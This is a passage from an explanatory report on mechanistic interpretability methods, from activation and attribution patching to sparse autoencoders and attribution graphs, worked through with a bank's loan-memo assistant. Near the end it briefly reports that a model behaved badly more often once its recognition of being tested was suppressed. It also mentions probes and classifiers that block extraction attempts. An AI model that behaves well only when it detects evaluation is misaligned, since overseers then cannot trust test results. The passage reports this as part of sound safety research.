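A high recovery score can also mean that a component comes late in the model and passes on the results of earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising shows that both components matter, but denoising picks out only the neuron, because its restored value already includes the result of the head's work. In the extreme case, copying the last layer's entire output at the final position always gives a recovery score of 1, regardless of which earlier components produced the answer.

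Path patching sends the replacement activation to only one chosen component, while everything else receives the original. An ordinary patch affects everything that comes later. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes path patching as extending patching from components to the connections between them.

Suppose a head in layer 9 copies information from the sentence about the gap. It might influence the recommendation by feeding the head in layer 20, or it might affect the output directly, while the head in layer 20 only strengthens or weakens the signal. Ordinary patching cannot distinguish these two cases. If patching only the connection between the two heads moves the logit difference almost as far as patching the layer 9 head's whole output, most of the influence runs through the head in layer 20.

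The 672 heads of the Llama model have 217,728 possible connections from an earlier layer to a later one, not counting the MLPs or the different positions. Path patching is therefore practical only after ordinary patching has produced a short list of components. The full set of components and connections behind one behaviour is called a circuit, and finding one is a larger task.

### Testing a stated algorithm

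Patching, as described so far, identifies which parts of a network matter but not what they compute. Causal abstraction starts with a hypothesis about the computation. An analyst writes down a simple algorithm that might describe the network, specifies where the network would store each intermediate value, and predicts the effect of copying the activations there from one run to another. The Stanford AI Lab calls this copying an interchange intervention. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing its variables has the same effects as changing the corresponding activations.

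The bank might suspect that the assistant works out the length of a gap in months and then compares it with the limit in the policy. Or it might think that a certain place in the network already holds a verdict, such as "gap too long". The assistant's answers would be the same either way, so no change to the prompt could settle the matter. An interchange intervention can:

1. Run a file with a seven-month gap and a six-month limit, and save the activation at the suspected place.
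2. Run a second file with a ten-month gap and a nine-month limit, which also breaks the rule.
3. Copy the saved activation into the second run.

If the place holds the number of months, the second run compares 7 with 9, and the assistant should lean towards "approve". If the place holds a verdict, the copied value is still "too long", and the assistant should still lean towards "decline". A "decline" is weaker evidence, because copying an activation that plays no part in the decision would also leave the answer unchanged. To show that the place holds a verdict, the bank needs another swap that should change the answer if it does.

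Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions in which the network does what the algorithm predicts. According to the Stanford post, a model can give perfect answers and still score imperfectly on this measure, because its solution works but differs from the algorithm's. The bank should count only the swaps that the algorithm predicts will change the output. Otherwise, an irrelevant location could score highly because swapping its activations leaves the output unchanged.

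This is a much stricter test than a single recovery score, and it yields a claim that a reviewer can understand, namely that the assistant compares the length of the gap with the limit. That claim could give some substance to the "general logic" that Annex IV of the AI Act requires. Finding the right place is hard because the number of possible locations and combinations of locations is enormous. The post suggests narrowing the search with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a value off the activations. A long search can still turn up a misleading match, and whether to trust a match depends on identification assumptions.

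A bank with the model's weights could also train the model on interchange interventions, so that it comes to follow the stated algorithm while still learning from ordinary data. The Stanford work did this with much simpler tasks than writing a loan memo.

### Estimating the effects from gradients

If the applicant's file is 1,000 tokens long, testing each of the 672 heads at each position takes 672,000 patched runs for one pair of prompts. Attribution patching replaces these with an estimate. It needs one ordinary run on each prompt and one backward pass, the computation that training uses to work out how to adjust the weights. The backward pass gives the gradient, which is the rate at which the output measure would change if an activation changed slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the actual difference between the two runs gives the estimated effect:

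$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

Here $M$ is the output measure, such as the logit difference, $a$ is the activation in the run that would receive the copy, and $\delta$ is the difference between the two runs' activations.

The estimate assumes that the effect is linear. Suppose the bank gradually moved the head in layer 20 from its value without the gap ($t = 0$) to its value with the gap ($t = 1$), and the logit difference followed the curve $-1.0 + 0.6t + 1.2t^2$. The full copy raises the logit difference by 1.8, as before. But the slope at $t = 0$ is 0.6, so attribution patching would estimate the effect as 0.6, a third of its true size.

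Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, investigated where such errors come from. They found that the curvature arises mainly in the later layers that process the patched value, not in the component itself. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component and almost uncorrelated with it. A correction based on the component's own curvature gave errors of more than 750%, which is worse than no correction. Theirs adds the next term of the Taylor expansion, computed through the whole network:

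$$\hat{\Delta}_2 = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

$H$, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives, which describe how the slope changes. In the loan example the extra term is 1.2, so the corrected estimate is 1.8, which is exact only because the invented curve has no higher-order terms. For curves that have them, Zhang and Wang divide the path from one activation to the other into several steps and correct each one.

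The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
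| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works well on the names task, except in Pythia, where the two runs' activations were so far apart that a single step overshot. On facts, even five steps remove less than a tenth of the error. One difference between the tasks is that the names task swapped names, while the factual task replaced a word with a random token. That is a more drastic change than a bank would make to a loan file, but the bank cannot know in advance which row its case resembles.

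These errors can change which components an analyst looks at. In GPT-2, one known head in the names circuit had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also suggest dividing the size of the second term by the size of the first and treating a ratio above 0.3 as a warning. In the loan example, the ratio is 1.2 / 0.6 = 2, far above that threshold. In tests on Pythia, the threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off.

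For a short list of heads, the correction seems roundabout because it takes a forward pass and two backward passes for each head, while an ordinary patch gives the true effect in one forward pass. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, more directly patch some components exactly and use the errors they find to correct the other estimates. Many of the errors on a single prompt go in the same direction, so the method patches a small representative sample and adds the median error to every unchecked estimate. It uses the rest of its budget to patch the components with the largest estimates.

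In Gemma 2 9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, correcting the estimates from a sample with 256 exact patches per layer left 17% to 26% less error than using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. The reduction was 14% to 18% in a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters. The sample has to be representative, because using the errors of the largest estimates to correct the others made the results worse in eight of nine settings. Carrying corrections over from earlier prompts was less reliable. It cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual questions but raised it by 52% on the names task in one model.

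Both papers measure success by agreement with activation patching. An estimate that matched patching exactly would therefore still give the bank's head a score of 0.10 in the noising direction and miss its backup.

### From one word to a whole memo

Most of these experiments measure a choice between two words at one position. *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models with applications to the financial services* (2024), the closest to the bank's field, asked GPT-2 small to identify possible violations of fair lending law. Drafting a memo is a very different task, because a memo has hundreds of tokens and the reasoning in it may determine the outcome long before the word "decline" appears. Wong and colleagues cite findings that a model's most likely first-token answer often differs from the answer it gives when it writes at length.

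One way around the limit is to score a whole answer. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of models that read numbers off bar charts, sums the token log-probabilities for each of two complete answers and computes the recovery score from the difference. This suits a number such as 1,250, which may take several tokens. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) also distinguishes between patching that measures the next token and patching that measures the whole sequence. For a 300-token memo, however, the score would mostly reflect phrasing. A patch that made the assistant write "seven months without work" instead of "a seven-month gap" could change the score a lot without changing the recommendation.

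*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) copies an attention head's output from each token of the written reasoning, one token at a time, into a run without reasoning, at the position just after "The answer is". The results for single tokens were so noisy that the paper averages them by part of speech. An auditor would learn something about nouns and verbs in general from these averages, but little about a particular sentence, such as the one on the applicant's income.

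The bank could instead combine patching with the counting it already does. The model processes the file before it writes the first word of the memo, so the bank can replace one head's outputs throughout the file, let the assistant write 100 memos and count the declines. Testing five heads in both directions would take 1,000 memos, plus 100 unpatched ones for each version of the file. Testing all 672 heads would take 134,400, so the bank would still need the one-word experiments to choose the five.

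This works for heads that act while the model reads the file, but the head in layer 20 acts while the model writes the memo. Once two memos differ by a word, their positions no longer correspond, so there is no matching activation to copy. For that head, the bank would have to use mean ablation, which removes everything the head does, not just its response to the gap.

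## Tracing a mechanism through features and circuits

Patching can show the bank that a head in layer 20 helps to turn the employment gap into a "decline", but not what information the head passes on. That information might be the number of months, a signal that the gap is too long, or something the bank has not thought of. The head may also do unrelated work on the same file. To investigate further, researchers break activations down into features, which are directions that each seem to represent one concept, and trace how the features influence one another.

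### Why a neuron rarely has one meaning

Many neurons in an MLP respond to several unrelated concepts, so a neuron is often a poor unit of analysis even though it computes a single number. In *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues give superposition as one likely reason. In superposition, a model that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many neurons.

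Suppose a tiny model has two neurons and has to keep track of three concepts. It gives each concept a direction, written here as the values of the two neurons:

- employment gap: (1, 0)
- low income: (−0.5, 0.87)
- missed payments: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron is active for all three, so its value means little on its own. A later layer can check for a concept by multiplying the neurons' values by that concept's direction and adding the results. If the file contains only a gap, the gap scores 1 and the others score −0.5, so a layer that ignores negative scores detects only the gap. With both a gap and a low income, those two score 0.5 each and missed payments scores −1, so the layer still detects the right concepts, but from weaker scores. With all three, the directions cancel out and every score is zero, so the arrangement works only if few concepts are active at once.

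### From activations to features

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much wider network that looks for such directions. It turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of feature activations $z$, most of them zero, and rebuilds $x$ from the list. In the standard form, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - (W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

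The autoencoder learns the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The squared term penalises errors in rebuilding $x$. The other term penalises the total feature activation, which pushes most features to zero. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer active features but makes the copy of $x$ less accurate. Some researchers drop the penalty and keep only the largest activations, as Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) did in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, with 48 per token. The objective doesn't measure whether a feature makes sense to a person, so people have to check that afterwards.

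A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place, which is not enough to trace a computation through an MLP. A transcoder uses almost the same objective, but it computes $z$ from the MLP's input and is trained to reproduce the MLP's output, so it can stand in for the MLP. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) found that, on an image generator, transcoders were about as accurate as sparse autoencoders, or slightly better, for the same number of active features.

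Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. This shortens the explanation when a model strengthens the same concept layer after layer. In their test on an analogy about capital cities, the path from prompt to answer averaged 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for ordinary transcoders. However, they acknowledge that the shorter path can hide a real mechanism. The ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer version left out.

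These dictionaries of features are large and imperfect. The biggest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) needed 17 hours on eight H100 processors to train one for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. A bank could avoid the expense of training by choosing a model that already has a published dictionary.

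### Searching for a circuit automatically

Before they had such dictionaries, researchers looked for circuits made of attention heads and MLPs. The standard example is indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, in which the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out by hand a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and heads near the end copy the remaining name. When the researchers ablated everything outside the circuit, the model kept 87% of its preference for the correct name over the repeated one.

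Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated much of this work in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. An analyst supplies the model, a set of prompts that show the behaviour, matching prompts that do not, a measure of the output and a threshold. The algorithm works backwards from the output, replacing each connection's value with its value on the matching prompt. If the output measure changes by less than the threshold, the algorithm permanently deletes the connection. The connections that remain are the circuit.

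Even a small model has many connections to search. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) counts 32,491 in GPT-2 small, 28,512 of them between heads. For the task of completing a range of years with a later year, Conmy and colleagues' algorithm kept only 68 connections, all of which people had already found by hand.

The threshold and the order of the search both affect the resulting circuit. The bank's two heads, in layers 20 and 23, can each partly replace the other. In a simplified example, the algorithm tests whole heads and deletes a head if removing it lowers the logit difference by less than a threshold of 0.4. If it tests the layer 23 head first, removing that head lowers the difference by only 0.1, so the algorithm deletes it. Removing the layer 20 head would then lower the difference by another 1.6, so that head stays. In the opposite order, removing the layer 20 head lowers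 the difference by only 0.3, so the algorithm deletes it and keeps the layer 23 head. Either way, the circuit contains only one of the two heads. With a threshold of 0.2, the algorithm would keep the layer 20 head and delete the layer 23 head in either order.

The ranking of components also depends on the value used to replace them. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* compares several ways of ranking components on the names task with the ranking from matched prompts. Replacing components with zero gave a rank correlation of 0.59, while replacing them with their average gave 0.83. The paper's own method, which uses the constant that least harms the model's performance, gave 0.91.

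### Building an attribution graph

A circuit of heads shows where information flows, but someone still has to work out what it is. Attribution graphs use features as the units, so the connections come with candidate meanings. Ameisen and colleagues build one for a single prompt and a single output token:

1. **Replace the MLPs with transcoders.** Their largest replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.
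2. **Correct and freeze.** For the prompt under study, they add back whatever the transcoders got wrong, as error terms, so that the output matches exactly. They also fix the attention weights and the normalisation (the rescaling step) at their values on this prompt. The direct influence of one feature on another is then linear.
3. **Compute the connections.** Each one is the activation of the source feature multiplied by its effective weight on the target.
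4. **Prune.** They discard the features and connections with the least influence on the output.
5. **Label and group.** People read texts on which each feature is active, name it and put similar features together.
6. **Intervene in the original model.** They suppress a group and check whether the output and the other groups change as the graph predicts.

The formula for a connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

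$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation and $w_{s \to t}$ the effective weight, summed over all the direct routes between the two features. Suppose the bank's model has a feature for unstable employment (the figures are invented). A feature for being out of work has an activation of 4.0 and a weight of 0.3, so it contributes 1.2. A feature for "seven months" contributes 2.0 × 0.25 = 0.5. One for caring for a relative contributes 3.0 × −0.2 = −0.6, and the error terms add 0.4. The total is 1.5, which is the input to the unstable-employment feature before its own activation function.

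Pruning is necessary because even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. With the default settings, pruning typically removes about nine in ten features and other nodes and cuts the explained share of behaviour by 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, a lenient threshold left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, while the default left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. An analyst can therefore get a readable graph of almost any size, but smaller graphs leave more out.

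### What Anthropic's papers found

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The graph had a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the right letter in the right position. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its letter, as predicted.

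The researchers also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the sum it wrongly claimed to have done only by carrying digits. One path works out the last digit while others estimate the rough size of the answer, and the paths combine near the end to give 95. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The test is stronger evidence for separate paths than for any exact account of how the model handles the digits.

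A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to nine kinds of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, highlights the paper's finding that the model uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. The paper also traced the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", where the graph suggests that the model first identifies Texas and then Austin.

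These are selected successes. Anthropic estimates, according to Knowledge Atlas, that only about 25% of prompts yield a satisfying insight. The researchers were judging their own understanding, so the figure doesn't measure how many of the graphs are correct. At that rate, a bank that traced 20 memos could expect to learn something useful from about five, and probably fewer, because a loan file is longer than most of the prompts in these papers.

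### What the graph leaves out

An error term has no incoming connections, so if much of the influence on "decline" comes from error terms, the analyst knows how much of the influence is unexplained but can't trace it to a part of the file.

Because the method freezes attention, the graph shows the information that a head moves from one position to another, but not why the head attended to that position. In the acronym example, the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acted mainly by changing where the model attended. In the loan case, the employment gap might matter because it makes the model attend to the policy passage on gaps. The graph would then show the passage's influence on the recommendation, but not the employment gap's role. The intervention tests do not reveal such effects either, because the researchers keep attention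 fixed in those too.

The graph can also be wrong about what it includes, because the replacement model may compute the same answer differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the original model, compared the effects on other features with the influence the graph predicted, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports substantial agreement between connections and interventions in 300 conversations of two to six turns, but the test covered only the 40 strongest connections between layers in each graph.

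When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the replacement model and the original model, the results were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A single short link in a graph is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain. In their case studies, they also use strong interventions, usually flipping the sign of a group's activations instead of removing them, and choosing the range of layers that suppresses the output most. This is a sensible way to test whether a group has any effect, but it exaggerates how much the group mattered on the original run.

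### Who writes the labels

People, or software they designed, supply the names in a graph. Ameisen and colleagues found human labels generally more reliable than automatic ones. They sometimes accepted features with mixed meanings, including one in the "Michael Jordan" group that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". Yang and colleagues, who traced circuits in a model that reads both images and text, also relied on human experts. But they ran their interventions on the transcoder version of the model, so their tests are weaker evidence about the original.

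*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) describes an attempt to reduce the manual work of reading these graphs. A graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model, contains 600 to 5,000 features, and an experienced reader needs about two hours to read it. At that rate, reading graphs for 20 memos would take 40 hours and yield perhaps five useful accounts.

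Their software tests each feature on four or five related prompts, then uses fixed rules to name and group the features. To check the groups, they suppressed the features for a city, its US state and that state's capital, and strengthened the corresponding features for a second state. If the labels were right, the model should then name the second state's capital. With Texas as the second state, this worked for 40 of 49 states using automatic labels for Texas, 38 using human labels and none using random features. Even in the test with human labels, the features for the other states were labelled automatically, because human labels existed only for the Texas graph.

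The success of the automatic labels varied by subject. Across all pairs of states, 72.8% of swaps worked. The rate was 77.8% when the model had to name the author of a book, 41.7% for the founder of a company and 18.9% for a painter. These are the best results from several combinations of groups and strengths, although the random features had the same advantage. The prompts follow a fixed template with one right answer, so the results do not show that the software could label a graph of a loan file.

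*Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library for computing and testing these graphs. Anthropic released the library with examples that nobody had yet analysed.

### Tracing an image generator

Mazur and colleagues extended the method to FLUX.1, an open-weight image generator that processes the prompt and the picture in two connected streams. They trained 32 transcoders, one for each stream in 16 of the model's blocks. Each graph explains one feature at one position and one denoising step, so no single graph explains a whole picture.

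Computing and testing a graph took 30 to 60 minutes on one H100, with a median of 40. The rank correlation between a graph's predictions and the effects of ablation in the original model averaged 0.68 for graphs explaining image features and 0.55 for graphs explaining text features. The 0.68 is close to the 0.72 for language models, though the tests differ. For image features, other features accounted for only 46% of the quantity to be explained, and error terms for 30%.

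The graphs suggested that the prompt matters most at the start. In a four-step version of the model, the text stream's share of the influence fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. An intervention supported this. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures when done in the first two steps, and from none when done in the last two.

They also tested whether a graph helps to fix a fault. The model often ignores requests for unusual colours, painting a stop sign red when the prompt asks for white. They used one graph to trace this to features that link stop signs with red, then suppressed the red feature and three of its sources in the graph. Across 240 pictures, this raised the share with the requested colour from 36.2% to 82.1%. Choosing the three extra features by how often they were active together with the red feature gave 76.7%, which was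 not significantly different statistically. However, suppressing the features chosen from the graph destroyed the object in only 13.8% of pictures, compared with 21.7% for the simpler method. On two other image generators, using the graph had a clearer advantage in colour as well.

### Whether simpler tools do as well

Until 2025, researchers had few common tests for these methods. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) then introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). Its first part measures how well a method finds the components and connections behind a task, such as the names task. Methods that estimate the importance of connections from gradients, or that learn which connections to keep, did best. The second part measures how well a method finds where a model stores a particular variable. Methods that used labelled examples of the variable did best, and sparse autoencoder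 features were no better than ordinary neurons.

Linear probes are an even simpler baseline. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. It needs labelled examples but no dictionary of features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on sparse autoencoder features with standard methods on 113 datasets. They chose conditions in which the features ought to help, such as scarce or mislabelled data. Probes on the features did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage.

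Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025). An ordinary linear probe detected harmful intent in users' prompts almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompts absent from its training data. Probes limited to a few sparse autoencoder features did clearly worse on these new kinds. The team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority, and in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) it set aside the aim of fully reverse-engineering models in favour of problems where it could measure progress. Barez and colleagues now list this pragmatic approach and the more ambitious one as separate research orientations.

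These comparisons are a strong argument against using sparse autoencoders to detect something already known. They are a weaker argument against using them to find a cause that nobody suspected, because someone has to decide what a probe should look for. A probe also cannot replace a causal test. If a probe can recover the applicant's postcode from the activations, the model has represented the postcode but may not have used it.

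### Uses on production systems

The clearest commercial use so far is detecting misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones, so the team designed probes that handle long prompts better. Google then used the findings to deploy misuse probes in public versions of Gemini.

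*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Anthropic, 2026) combines a linear probe with a separate classifier to block attempts to get dangerous information out of Claude. A lightweight check screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a check that uses more compute. The system used about one-fortieth of the baseline's compute and refused 0.05% of requests in production traffic.

Anthropic has also used internal features to assess a model before release. For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card (2025), researchers suppressed internal representations linked to recognising that a situation is a test. The model then behaved badly more often in some tests, which means its good results had depended partly on that recognition. Anthropic considered this alongside its behavioural tests and released the model.

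Google and Anthropic have used interpretability to decide which requests to block, and Anthropic has also used it to judge how far to trust its test results. Neither use involves telling a customer why a model wrote a particular answer. A bank could use similar probes, for instance to flag memos in which the assistant may have relied on medical information, but it would still have to test whether that information changed the recommendation.

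### A feature-level account of the loan memo

Suppose the bank builds a graph for the applicant's file at the point where the memo reads "The recommendation is to". The logit difference between "decline" and "approve" is +2.0, as in the patching example. After pruning and grouping, the direct contributions are (invented figures):

| Group | Contribution to the logit difference |
|---|---|
| "Gap longer than the limit" | +0.9 |
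| "Low income" | +0.4 |
| "Caring for a relative" | −0.3 |
| Error terms | +0.6 |
| Everything else | +0.4 |
| Total | +2.0 |

An analyst might write that the gap pushed the model towards "decline" more than the income did, and that caring for a relative counted slightly in the applicant's favour. To test this, the bank removes the "gap longer than the limit" group from the original model. The logit difference falls from 2.0 to 1.3, so the group affects the output in the predicted direction, but less than the graph implied.

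The software computes the contributions and the test result, but people choose which word to explain and how much to prune. They also read the example texts, name and group the features, and pick the paths worth reporting. The label "gap longer than the limit" is therefore an interpretation. The same features might respond to any number that exceeds a limit, such as a loan amount above a maximum. The bank can test this by checking whether the features are active in files that have no employment gap but break a different rule.

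The account is also incomplete. In the patching example, replacing the sentence about the gap moved the logit difference by 3.0, but this group contributes only 0.9. The rest of the gap's influence may lie in other groups, in the error terms or in changes to the model's attention. The graph covers only one word, and the memo opening before it may already have made "decline" likely.

The bank cannot tell the applicant that her postcode played no part just because the table has no group for it. Pruning may have removed the postcode's features, or its influence may sit in the error terms or in the frozen attention. Changing the postcode in the file and counting the declines would capture its influence through all of these routes and would not require any feature labels.

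## Checking a causal explanation before relying on it

The bank got a recovery score of 0.60 when it copied one head's output into the run without the employment gap. Anyone with the model and the two files can repeat that measurement. The bank also wants to conclude that this head carries information about the gap to the word "decline" when the assistant writes a memo normally, with nothing copied between runs. The score supports that conclusion only under certain conditions, called identification assumptions.

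### What patches and features have to assume

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three assumptions behind activation patching:

- The components under study account for every route by which the cause reaches the output. The bank's head fails this on its own, because a second head in layer 23 can do much of its work.
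- The patch does not open a route that the model leaves unused on ordinary inputs.
- The output measure captures the behaviour in question. The bank measured a preference between two words at one position, while the applicant cares about the recommendation in a whole memo.

Claims about features need other assumptions. The dictionary has to contain the features the model uses, rather than just one of many workable ways of splitting up its activations. Each feature has to be indivisible and stand for a single concept, and together the features have to cover everything that affects the output. Lin and Liu cite 2025 experiments by Leask and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one, and features in the larger autoencoder broke down into combinations of simpler features.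 The bank's group "gap longer than the limit" might therefore split into several features in another dictionary, with different contributions to the recommendation.

In May 2026, Lin and Liu reported on whether 10 research papers stated such assumptions. The sample included the papers on the hand-made circuit for the names task and the algorithm that automated such searches. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed them in part, and four did not discuss them at all. Five papers used a score, such as faithfulness or alignment, instead of arguing that the proposed mechanism was the cause. Only two clearly distinguished the score from the argument, and both were critiques of existing methods.

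Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and again found no dedicated assumptions section. This result is weak because the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, whereas such a section would be in the body of a paper. Lin and Liu also do not say whether the 30 exclude the first 10. The coders agreed only modestly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 on how far a paper discloses its assumptions. Depending on how one settles their disagreements, 19 or 26 papers substitute a score for an argument. Lin and Liu take the low agreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but it could equally mean that abstracts are the wrong place to look for them.

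The first 10 papers are better evidence because the coder searched their main text. But there was only one coder, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the audit shows that prominent work omits these statements but not how common the omission is.

### Patches that work through an unused direction

The bank copied a head's whole output. Researchers who think that one direction within an activation carries a concept often copy only the value along that direction:

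$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Here $h$ is the activation in the run that receives the copy, $h'$ is the activation in the other run, and $v$ is the direction, a vector of length 1. A common way to find $v$ is distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains $v$ so that the patch changes the output as intended.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can go wrong, using a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values ($x$, 0, $x$), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which is always $x$. The first value has no effect on the output. The second could have one, but it is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

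Suppose someone runs this network on 1 and patches in a run on 5, along the direction halfway between the first two hidden values. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as intended, even though the third value, the only one the network normally uses, has not changed. The patch took the difference between the two runs from the first value and changed the output through the second.

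Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small on the names task. They looked for the direction that encodes which name came first, and measured how much each patch reduced the margin by which the model scored the correct name above the wrong one. A reduction of more than 100% means the wrong name scores higher on average.

| What they copied | Reduction in preference | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
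|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation, layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction within it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, minus the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole running total after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction within it | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, minus the part that the main name-copying heads do not read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying only the learned direction in the MLP nearly halved the preference, but copying the whole activation slightly strengthened it. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output also eliminated most of the direction's effect. In the running total, the effect remained after the same removal, so Makelov and colleagues accept that direction as one the model really uses.

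Testing on new prompts did not expose the problem in the MLP, because the misleading direction still worked on sentences with names, objects and templates that were absent from training. The researchers found a stronger misleading direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Hase and colleagues had found that editing a model's weights can change a fact even when the edited layers do not seem to store it, and the researchers suggest that unused routes explain this too.

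Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion and regard it as an ordinary fact about how networks represent information. Their best argument applies Makelov's test to the third value in the toy network, which both sides regard as sound. A patch along that direction, without the part that cannot affect the output, moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the direction the network uses. Wu and colleagues also regard changing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, whereas Makelov and colleagues had argued that one component among several can matter without changing the answer on its own.

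The reply shows that the test can raise a false alarm, so the bank should not treat a failure as proof that the patch worked through an unused route. It does less to answer the underlying concern that a patch can work through such a route. That may not matter for steering a model, but the bank wants to explain a memo that the assistant has already written, and a route that was inactive on that run cannot have contributed to it.

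A simpler warning sign is that part of an activation has more effect than the whole. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of copying all of it. If one direction moves the output three times as far as the whole activation does, the rest must move it in the opposite direction. They found such a case in a small Qwen2.5 model tested on film reviews. DAS usually rewards larger effects, so it tends to pick these directions. Changing only the training objective to target the effect of the whole activation removed most of the excess. By this standard, even the sound direction in the table has a somewhat inflated effect, at 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole activation.

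Copying a whole head involves no training, so the bank's 0.60 cannot be inflated in this way. However, the patch combines one head's response to a gap with other components' responses to a file without one. No real file produces that combination, so the second assumption could still fail.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even when a patch works through the model's normal route, several explanations of what the model is doing can remain. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted these explanations for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program can compute XOR by checking for "A or B, but not both", or for "A without B, or B without A".

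The researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each had, on average, 535.8 interpretations as logic gates consistent with its activations, or 45,543 in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. Both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways of placing them. When the researchers repeated the experiment with hidden layers of two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation.

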